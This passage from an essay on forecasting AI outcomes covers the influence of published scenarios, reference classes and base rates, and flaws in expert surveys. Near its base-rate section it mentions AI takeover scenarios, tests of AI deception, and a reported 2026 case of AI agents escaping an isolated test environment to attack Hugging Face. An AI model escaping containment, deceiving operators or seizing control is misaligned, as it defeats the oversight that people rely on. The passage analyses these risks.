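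### Stories that change the odds

A published scenario can also affect the events it describes. Marcus thought *AI 2027* would speed up the race its authors wanted to slow. It tells investors that enormously powerful AI is close, which helps AI companies raise money, and it tells officials in Washington and Beijing that falling behind would be disastrous.

Kokotajlo said this worry sometimes kept him awake. He expected companies to cite the scenario to investors, and to use the danger from China as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. But he thought they would have found other excuses without it, and that people can avoid a danger only if they know about it. He was less troubled by the idea that AI systems might learn to seize power by reading about it in their training data. He argued that nobody should trust an AI that is safe only if it never reads such a story.

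If publishing a scenario changes how people act, forecasters can't simply report the probability they held beforehand. Suppose they give a catastrophe a 20% chance if nobody reads their story. That chance might fall to 15% if the story mainly alarms regulators, or rise to 25% if it mainly excites investors. They would have to predict the story's influence to know which figure to publish.

### Measuring the effect on readers

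The experiments described here were about elections, floods, illnesses and diplomatic crises, so they give reason to expect an effect from AI scenarios but don't measure its size. Researchers could adapt Tversky and Kahneman's design fairly easily by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, or an equally vivid story in which AI progress slows, or nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probability of the same dated event, such as AI systems doing most AI research by 2030.

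A difference between the groups would show that stories change beliefs, but some of the change might come from what readers learned from the arguments rather than from the drama. A fourth group could read the same arguments and evidence as a plain list. If the story changed people's probabilities more than the list did, the extra change would come from the storytelling. Researchers could ask again a month later to see whether it lasted. They would still have to wait to see whether a large number of the predicted events happened before they could tell which group's probabilities were better.

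## What base rates can say about futures without precedent

One defence against a vivid story is to set it aside and ask how similar cases turned out. Psychologists call this the *outside view*, as opposed to the *inside view*, which works from the details of the case, as a scenario does. The outside view works well for railways and school curricula, which have many predecessors. Advanced AI has few or none, depending on what counts as a predecessor, and people who disagree about that can draw very different probabilities from the same history.

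### From similar cases to a forecast

Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. As Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the members wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

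Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes the method in three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past cases, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Find how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the present case with that distribution, and adjust for relevant differences.

Flyvbjerg reports that the real costs of railways exceeded forecasts by 44.7% on average. Suppose the planners of a new line have studied it closely and expect an overrun of only 5%. If such studies have predicted past overruns poorly, we might give the planners' estimate a weight of 20% and the railway average a weight of 80%. The adjusted forecast is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 44.7%, or about 37%.

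The method avoids much of the trouble with stories, because nobody has to imagine what will cause the delay. Flyvbjerg helped develop it for the UK government, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he accepts two limits that matter for AI. Past cases may give no warning of an outcome more extreme than any of them, and a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology.

### Which past cases?

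A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which have different death rates. An insurer can look for people who are all three, but will find fewer of them. The same event can belong to many classes, and its estimated probability depends on which class is used. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty the *reference class problem*.

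Treating probabilities as credences doesn't remove the problem. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that basically every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering them. Even if that is right, a forecaster has to choose a model before she can act on its prediction.

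With AI, the possible classes differ so much that they don't even answer the same question.

| AI treated as | What past cases might show | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology | Whether it destroys humanity | Almost certainly not |
| A general-purpose technology, like electricity | How fast it changes the economy | Over decades |
| A research goal that nobody has reached | When someone reaches it | A small chance each year |
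| A new dominant species | What happens to the previous one | Possibly disaster |

Treating AI as just another technology gives the most reassuring answer. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027*, discusses this approach in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He says that most technologies don't destroy the world, which supports a low starting probability, but that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The fact that no technology has done so yet is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to count one that had ended humanity.

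Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt even very useful inventions slowly. In a reply, *AI is not normal technology*, a critic concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology did, and an average of earlier technologies can't answer that.

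The species comparison is based on how capable AI might become. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, predicts a world where humans are no longer the most capable or intelligent actors. The nearest precedent is the spread of humans, during which other human species and many large animals died out. That is close to a single case, and it differs from AI because the species that died out didn't design humans or decide whether to create them, whereas people make both choices about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison entirely because they see AI as a tool that people can keep under control.

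A forecaster might combine the classes by weighting them. Suppose she gives 90% weight to the new-technology class, where she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, and 10% to the species class, where she puts it at 50%. Her overall figure is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. If she lowers the weight on the species class to 1%, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Both calculations use the same history, so the result depends almost entirely on how apt she finds the species comparison.

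### Seventy years of trying

Treating AI as an unfinished research project allows a more detailed calculation. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. He counted a system as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

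The simplest answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, used earlier for the untested coin. Applied to 64 years of research without success, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But when research began, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is far too optimistic for such an ambitious project. The figures also depend on the unit of time. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the chance of success within those first ten years rises to 99%.

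Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a probability *p*, chosen by looking at other projects. In the version he preferred, the chance of success in the next year, after *n* years without it, is

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

He illustrated the formula with rain in an unfamiliar country. A visitor who first puts the daily chance of rain at 1/2 should lower her estimate to 1/(2 + 10), or 1/12, after ten dry days. If she had started at 1/50, she should lower it only to 1/60, because ten dry days would not surprise her.

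Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2026, so that *n* is 70. With *p* = 1/300, the chance for the next year is 1/370. The chance of ten more years without success is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

or about 97.4%, which leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI within the decade. With *p* = 1/50, the same calculation gives 119/129 for ten more failures and so a 7.8% chance of success. The method reproduces Davidson's own results for 2036, which were 4.2% and 12% when he started from 64 failures and looked 16 years ahead.

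These ten-year figures are illustrations, because they ignore everything known about current AI systems, but they show where the answer comes from. The table applies the formula to the values of *p* that Davidson drew from four reference classes.

| Past cases | First-year chance, *p* | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% |
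| The same: conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Developments that transformed work and society: upper bound | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020: upper bound | 1/100 | 5.6% |

The ten-year chance varies 24-fold within the first class alone. With *p* = 1/300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 only raises the chance from 2.6% to 3.0%. The starting date matters more when *p* is high, but it still matters less than *p* itself.

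Seventy years of failure to build AGI are therefore weaker evidence than they may seem. They lower a first-year chance of 1/300 only to 1/370, because someone who started at 1/300 already expected a long wait. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 had to be relying mainly on a belief that it would have looked centuries away even in 1956.

The evidence for *p* is thin. Davidson thought the most relevant class was technologies that a scientific field is deliberately pursuing, and he listed eleven successes with a median completion time of 75 years. In his conservative estimate, he allowed for the failed projects that such a list leaves out. The best data concerned mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant class. He called all his arguments for *p* fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a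 factor of three or more.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that AI research had no clear "first trial", so asking for its probability made no sense. This objection can be partly answered. In Davidson's preferred version, a first-trial probability of *p* = 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 years, and a person can consider that claim without imagining a first trial, though they still have little to base an estimate on.

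Davidson also tried counting attempts by effort instead of time. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using years of researchers' work and 15% using the computing power used to develop AI. Effort was growing quickly, so measuring by effort gave many more attempts in the same period. Combining the measures gave him a central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

His method deliberately leaves out how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term predictions too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. A forecaster who has watched AI take over much of its developers' programming should use that evidence, which the isolated person lacks.

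### Past predictions about AI

People who have heard decades of failed predictions about AI may want to use those predictions as a reference class. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of them and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which, if correct, suggests that expertise adds little.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a mistake in a spreadsheet, and both researchers agreed. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's appeal to experts. The analysis had treated the column as recording who was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

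Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person making them.

| Who predicted | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ considerably, though the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show that any group knew more. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so their optimism may have led them into the field rather than come from working in it.

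The failures are also hard to count because several can have the same cause. If twenty people predicted AGI by 2000, all twenty were wrong because nobody had built it by then. Counting these as twenty independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence against the next prediction. The failures are a reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, but they provide little evidence about when it will arrive.

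### Trends as reference classes

Forecasters who expect rapid progress usually start from a trend. Extrapolating from a trend is also an outside view, but it needs a different base rate, which is how often trends of this kind continue for as long as the forecast requires.

Suppose a measure of AI capability has doubled every year for six years. Laplace's rule gives a 7/8 chance that it doubles again next year, and a 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11, or about 64%, chance that it doubles in each of the next four years. The rule is as crude here as it was for AGI, and a count of how long similar trends in computing have lasted would give a much better estimate. Still, even this rough calculation leaves about a 36% chance that the trend breaks within four years.

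A forecaster also has to check that the trend measures what she wants to predict. *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026, and OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Such results are good evidence that AI will do more programming and mathematics over the next few years. They are weaker evidence about research as a whole, because researchers also choose problems and judge results, and because Anthropic's figure is self-reported.

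The step from capability to economic change is longer still. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan says that AI's effects will take decades because so many things have to go right first, though rising charts lead many technology leaders to expect sudden upheaval. He and Kapoor point to fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where institutions still make predictions about individuals mainly with decades-old statistical methods.

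In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes this choice of cases. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious institutions, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both figures can be right, because people can try a tool without reorganising their work around it. The AI Futures Project's argument is stronger for AI companies, which can use their own systems immediately, than for the whole economy.

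Trends in harm are even less helpful for the extreme cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI, as analysts have done with deaths from terrorism. AI has caused too few deaths for a good trend line, and any line would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But it would describe today's AI, while the worry is about much more capable systems.

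### The case against probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to people making such estimates, but they think officials who restrict what people can do owe them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs. They consider three ways to justify a probability and find that each fails.

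Induction estimates a probability from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for setting a premium. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

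Deduction relies on a trusted model of how the event comes about. Scientists have such a model for asteroid impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory connects AI progress, government decisions and human survival. Some researchers have used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control AGI.

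That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the low estimates from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections can't settle who is right, because that skill may not carry over to AI.

They add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare risks. Suppose one forecaster knows every true probability and another is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If their questions cover the whole range of probabilities evenly, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently with one common scoring method, and around a trillion with another.

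That result depends on mixing rare events with ordinary ones. Checking only the low probabilities can expose the problem much sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, she should expect about ten to happen. Almost certainly none will, and there would be only about a 0.004% chance of seeing none if her 1% were right. It is harder to find 1,000 independent events that resemble extinction from AI.

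Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasting and decision-making researchers George Wright and Paul Goodwin worry that probabilities for unprecedented events can't be checked. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, they observe that weather forecasters become well calibrated because they soon learn whether it rained. Nobody gets such feedback on unprecedented events, so any bias in the probabilities goes unnoticed. Wright and Goodwin think that planners may then give these events a probability near zero, or never think of them at all. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite error, inflated estimates, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it, but neither pair can measure which error is larger without a record of outcomes.

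Wright and Goodwin's cases also suggest that there can be evidence an event is coming even when it has no base rate. They say the September 11 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron had no suitable reference class, but they also cite an argument that decision-makers had the information needed to foresee both. The same could be true of AI. For example, tests of whether systems deceive their operators bear on the risk, even though nobody can convert the results into a frequency.

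### Replies and later positions

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Alexander's earlier defence of probabilities for one-off events. He argues that everyone already makes such judgements in words. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and use the same words for the Andromeda galaxy, which is far less likely. Percentages would show the difference. Someone can give a percentage without claiming to know much, as the earlier example of the two coins shows.

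He also points to Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters whose probabilities are well calibrated. He says an oil trader would do better using their 17% for a presidential impeachment than a random figure, and sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of the event. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a tentative opinion.

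He goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge at all should give a 50% chance to AI being capable of destroying the world. That figure comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, and a different division would give a different figure, as with *60+ Possible Futures*.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They say their objection is the empirical one that the available estimates of extinction risk are unreliable and lack justification. Alexander's examples don't answer this, because the forecasting group Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose answers later became known. His argument is a good defence of stating one's credence, but it doesn't settle how much a government should rely on that credence.

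A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out a more direct weakness. The essay's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is also a claim about probability, with no better reference class or theory behind it. If the uncertainty is as deep as Narayanan and Kapoor say, it should weaken their confidence in this claim too. They answer in advance that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, but a principle about who must justify a policy isn't evidence about how likely either outcome is.

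Another commenter pointed out that the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth if nobody acts has a clear meaning, whereas AI exists only because people build it, and they try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. Officials would therefore learn more from forecasts conditional on a specific policy, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, than from a single probability of doom.

Since then, Narayanan and Kapoor have made forecasts of their own. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they see as the median outcome. They say they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, but calling an outcome the median implies one. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for making society more resilient instead of, for example, restricting what companies can release. This fits their earlier advice to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates.

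Narayanan qualified their framework in the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, calling it correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to do this within two to ten years, and it disputes that policymakers can set aside a category of "speculative risk". The two sides could therefore agree on what follows from slow progress and still disagree about the future, because they assign very different probabilities to such a discontinuity.

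Lohn (2026), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between them. He accepts that empirical evidence about AI catastrophe is scarce and that experts' judgements may be the best available. But he argues that analysts don't have to express those judgements as probabilities, and recommends other ways of describing uncertainty.

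### What a base rate can justify

The different comparisons mostly agree on the near-certain entry in the illustrative list, that AI does more useful work in 2030 than in 2026. People kept finding more uses for electricity, computers and the internet once they were widespread. But a few famous examples can't justify near-certainty on their own. By Laplace's rule, thirty successes in thirty cases support a probability of 31/32, or about 97%, and reaching 99% would take 98 successes in 98 cases. Much of the confidence has to come from the continued spread of existing systems, the predetermined element discussed earlier.

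Whether it is likely that progress will keep roughly its present pace until 2030 depends on how long that pace has already lasted. Six years gave a 64% chance of four more. Two years would give only 3/7, or 43%, which is hard to call likely. A forecaster who thinks the present pace began with a recent acceleration therefore has a weaker case for expecting it to last until 2030 than one who sees a single long trend, even if they agree on next year's figures.

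A base rate alone cannot support the 15% that earlier examples gave the plausible entry, that AI systems carry out most AI research by 2030. If this is about as hard as AGI, Davidson's formula gives a four-year chance of 1.1% with *p* = 1/300 and 3.3% with *p* = 1/50. Raising the first figure to 15% would require evidence about 16 times as probable if the automation is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, and raising the second would require evidence about 5 times as probable. AI's growing share of programming might be strong enough evidence, particularly since automating research may be easier than full AGI. But anyone who gives 15% is relying mostly on what is happening inside AI companies, and should be ready to explain how strong that evidence is.

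The speculative entry, that AI takes control from human institutions by 2040, has no past cases to count. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) dismissed the thesis of existential risk from AI as a speculative hypothesis rather than a demonstrated probability. But the fact that weak systems have not taken over is poor evidence about strong ones. In 2026, according to *Is This the Singularity?*, hundreds of AI agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That makes some steps in a takeover story easier to believe, although breaking into a website is very far from governing a country. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier technologies can reasonably leave the entry in the bottom tier, while one who compares it with a more capable species has reason to move it up.

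## How likelihoods are elicited from experts and forecasters

When a probability can't be estimated from past cases, researchers usually get the number for a likelihood ranking by asking people. *Elicitation* is the procedure for drawing out and recording their credences. Few people already have a probability in mind for an AI catastrophe, so their answers depend partly on the wording of the question, the options offered and any examples given with it. The result also depends on how researchers combine the answers.

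### Surveys, Delphi rounds, tournaments and markets

In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions and take the mean or median of their answers. Surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but someone who misunderstands a question usually doesn't find out.

A *Delphi study* repeats a survey in rounds. Between rounds, participants see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate, and anyone who misread a question has a chance to notice. But answers can converge because people drift towards the average, even if the average is wrong.

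In a forecasting tournament, the organisers score participants once the outcomes are known. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she reports 90% instead, she expects a penalty of 0.25, so she has an incentive to report what she believes.

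In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. Someone who gives the event a 40% chance expects to profit by buying at 30 cents, and purchases like hers push the price up. This is why people often read the price as a probability.

Both kinds of incentive weaken when the outcome is far away. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar that arrives in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today. Even a trader who is certain that something will happen by 2100 shouldn't pay more than that for a contract that pays a dollar in 2100. A market can pay interest on the stakes, but many traders still wouldn't live to collect. A tournament score that arrives in 2100 won't motivate many people either.

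Prediction markets work even less well for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. A trader who gives extinction a 20% chance has no reason to buy a contract that pays out only if everyone is dead, and can safely sell one at any price. The price should therefore fall towards zero whatever traders believe. Similarly, a forecaster who says 0% loses no points if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecast.

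Organisers can partly avoid these problems by scoring people on how well they predict other people's answers, such as another group's forecasts or a panel's later verdict, because those answers can be observed. However, this changes the question, since a person may expect the panel to be wrong.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, run between September and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. It divided the risks of AI into 24 categories, and each expert rated the severity of those they knew about.

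For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

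| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
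| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have had different policies in mind. The lower estimates therefore show that experts expect mitigations to help, but don't measure the effect of any particular policy.

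The order of the risks is much less certain than the decimals suggest, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The order also depends on what the experts were asked. Competitive dynamics ties for first place on severity but comes fourth in the table on the chance of catastrophe. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, people's overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

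The 24 probabilities also can't simply be combined into a chance of any AI catastrophe, because the categories overlap and many of the risks probably share causes. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 71% likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't assess this joint probability.

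The broad definition of "catastrophic" explains some of the high figures. Either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss qualified, and the loss is much easier to imagine within five years. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already exceeded that in a year. The figures may also be high because the experts specialized in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the areas they knew, where they might be especially worried.

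*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of another panel, reports lower numbers. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031 was 25%. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, although multiplying medians is only a rough guide. Fifty deaths would be enough for this event, yet the Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. Their definition included harm to institutions and their figures were averages, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a ranking that took one number from each study could easily list a catastrophe as more likely than a much smaller accident.

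### How wording changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments and estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Changing how the question was asked produced a much larger gap in surveys of the public linked to the tournament. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, when they filled in "1 in X" and saw example odds, such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

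At least two explanations are possible. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may type 1% because it is the smallest whole number available, while "1 in X" makes it easy to write a smaller probability. The examples could also have shown people what very small odds mean or nudged them towards numbers of a similar size. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers would need two more groups, one answering in percentages with the examples and one in "1 in X" without them.

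Knowing what moved the answers would still not show which answer was better. A 5% chance of extinction would justify enormous precautions, while a 1 in 15 million chance would be negligible by comparison. The surveys give a good reason not to treat either median as the public's settled belief.

Wording affects experts' forecasts too. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines would outperform people. One version of the question asked about all tasks, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. Another asked about automating all occupations, and the median was 2116. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025), an online critique, cites this 69-year difference as evidence that wording can strongly affect forecasts.

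If an occupation is just a set of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later. Some people dispute that premise, because a job may involve more than separate tasks. Respondents may also think of surgeons and judges when asked about "all occupations", and of the kinds of test that AI already passes when asked about "all tasks". Whatever the reason, a ranking could call full automation by 2050 more likely than not if it used the tasks question, and very unlikely if it used the occupations question. Readers usually see only one of the two dates. For example, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) mentions 2047 in its summary of the survey, but not 2116.

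### What the LEAP panel answered

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of LEAP's first three waves, with 339 experts on the panel. Tetlock and Narayanan, whose work on scenarios and on extinction probabilities appeared earlier, are co-authors.

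In one question, panelists considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. The institute used matching scenarios in a later survey of economists, and the table summarises them.

| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | It handles about half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | They can load a dishwasher in some homes |
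| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | It handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | They do the dishes as quickly as people |
| Rapid | AI shortens years of research to months or days | It surpasses all freelance software engineers | They can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios described what AI could do at a reasonable cost, not how widely people would use it. The panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, leaving 49% for the moderate one.

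The report presented these shares as probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance that progress would level off near its current state. The institute's announcement gave "a 23% chance" of rapid progress without mentioning that the figure was the chance of the rapid scenario being the closest match of three.

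Bouchard objected within days that the best match can still be a poor one, so the chance that "rapid" fits best is higher than the chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true. The institute accepted this. She later raised the more serious problem that the panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

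An invented example shows how much information is lost. Anna is sure that exactly 25% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Beth thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will advance so dramatically that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that none will.

| Forecaster | Average share she expects to choose "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25% | 0% |
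| Beth | 25% | 25% |

With a squared-error penalty, both should answer 25%, because the average of the possible shares gives the lowest expected penalty. A report that described both answers as "a 25% chance of rapid progress" would misstate Anna's answer, though not Beth's.

### Three questions in one

titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* timeline model, found that the report had mixed up three questions. The main text described the chance that progress would be rapid. A footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The actual survey question was what share of the panel would choose it. Even a perfectly rational expert could give a different number for each.

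Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. If the organisers penalise the squared distance between forecast and result, her best answer is the average share she expects, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Her best answer would be 20% if they penalised the plain distance, because she gives that result a 77% chance. According to titotal, the institute used squared errors, but few people would work out their best answer in the middle of a long survey.

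Working backwards from the published 23% to an expert's own probability of rapid progress is just as difficult. If the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. If the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, it means a chance of only about 4%. If the expected shares are 70% and 5%, it means about 28%. The same answer could put rapid progress in different tiers, and the survey didn't collect the information needed to choose between them.

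Some panelists probably also answered the wrong question. The question filled three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it as being about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The published average may therefore combine answers to different questions, which no formula can separate afterwards.

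### The institute's defence and correction

The institute's researchers asked about the panel so that they could check in 2030 which experts had forecast well. People may still disagree then about whether progress was slow, moderate or rapid, but it will be possible to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that stubborn experts might call any outcome "rapid", and that asking them about their peers separates their own views from what they expect a more reliable group to say.

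As titotal replied, one question can't separate an expert's view of AI progress from their view of the other panelists. An expert who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress has an even chance, or that the panelists will choose more or less at random. Asking about other people can be useful, such as when respondents might be embarrassed to give their own views, but it doesn't directly measure what each expert believes.

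Karger also argued that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Both critics accepted that this was one question out of 18, but it was one of only a few about AI progress as a whole, and the one most people would look at to see how soon experts expected AI to change the world.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. The new wording was that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. That is accurate but harder to understand than the original, and it doesn't answer the question most readers have. The earlier version kept circulating. A December blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gave the result both as a share of panelists and as a 23% chance.

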